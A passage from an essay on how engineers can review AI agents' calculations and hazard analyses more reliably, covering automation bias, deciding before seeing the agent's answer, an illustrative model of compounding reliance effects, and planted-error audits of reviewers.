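Holding a named person responsible may also improve the checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But accountability does not increase the 96 seconds available to check each calculation.

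### Making review stronger

The best-supported measure is for the reviewer to reach an answer before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on wrong advice. For the bracket, this takes a few minutes. For a large model, the reviewer could at least write down the expected loads, supports and critical locations, and a rough estimate of the stress, before opening the agent's report.

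Siddique gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit in hazard analysis, where the hard part is thinking of every hazard. Engineers who start from an AI's list tend to think in its categories and spend most of their time verifying its entries. They also doubt hazards they identify themselves if the AI left them out, and managers who have seen the AI produce a list in minutes give them less time. In Siddique's model, these four effects multiply.

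Some invented numbers show how much that could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80 per cent of the hazards and the AI finds 60 per cent. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find

1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92,

or 92 per cent. If the engineer starts from the AI's list and each of the four effects removes a fifth of the engineer's remaining ability, that ability falls to 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.33. Together they then find

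1 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.73,

which is worse than the engineer alone. Nobody has measured the four effects in safety engineering, so the size of the loss is a guess. Siddique's conclusion is that companies should qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool. That is a sensible aim, given that the same agent could help or harm depending on when the engineer sees its work. Siddique also describes a version in which the engineer finishes first and the AI then looks for gaps, which makes good use of a tireless reader.

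An agent's report can also make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link that opens the load report at the right page, with the surrounding notes visible, should therefore help a reviewer more than a paragraph arguing that the load is an ultimate load.

Planted errors show how well a review works, which a signature can't. If an office plants 20 wrong margins in a year's reviews and the engineers catch 17, they have missed 15 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 34 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), but most companies today don't have even this rough an estimate. The office has to track every planted error and remove it before release.

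It is less certain that planted errors also make reviewers more alert. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they were right, but explanations still misled them on two of the three tasks. It would be safer to use planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and to change the review procedure if the results are poor.

There is even less evidence for keeping records of what was checked, and most of it is indirect. The silent approvals in He's paper show how little anyone can learn afterwards from a bare approval. A box marked "load status verified" would add little, since a hurried engineer can tick it in a second. A record that the reviewer can't copy from the agent's report would be better, such as a margin the reviewer calculated and saved before the report could be opened.
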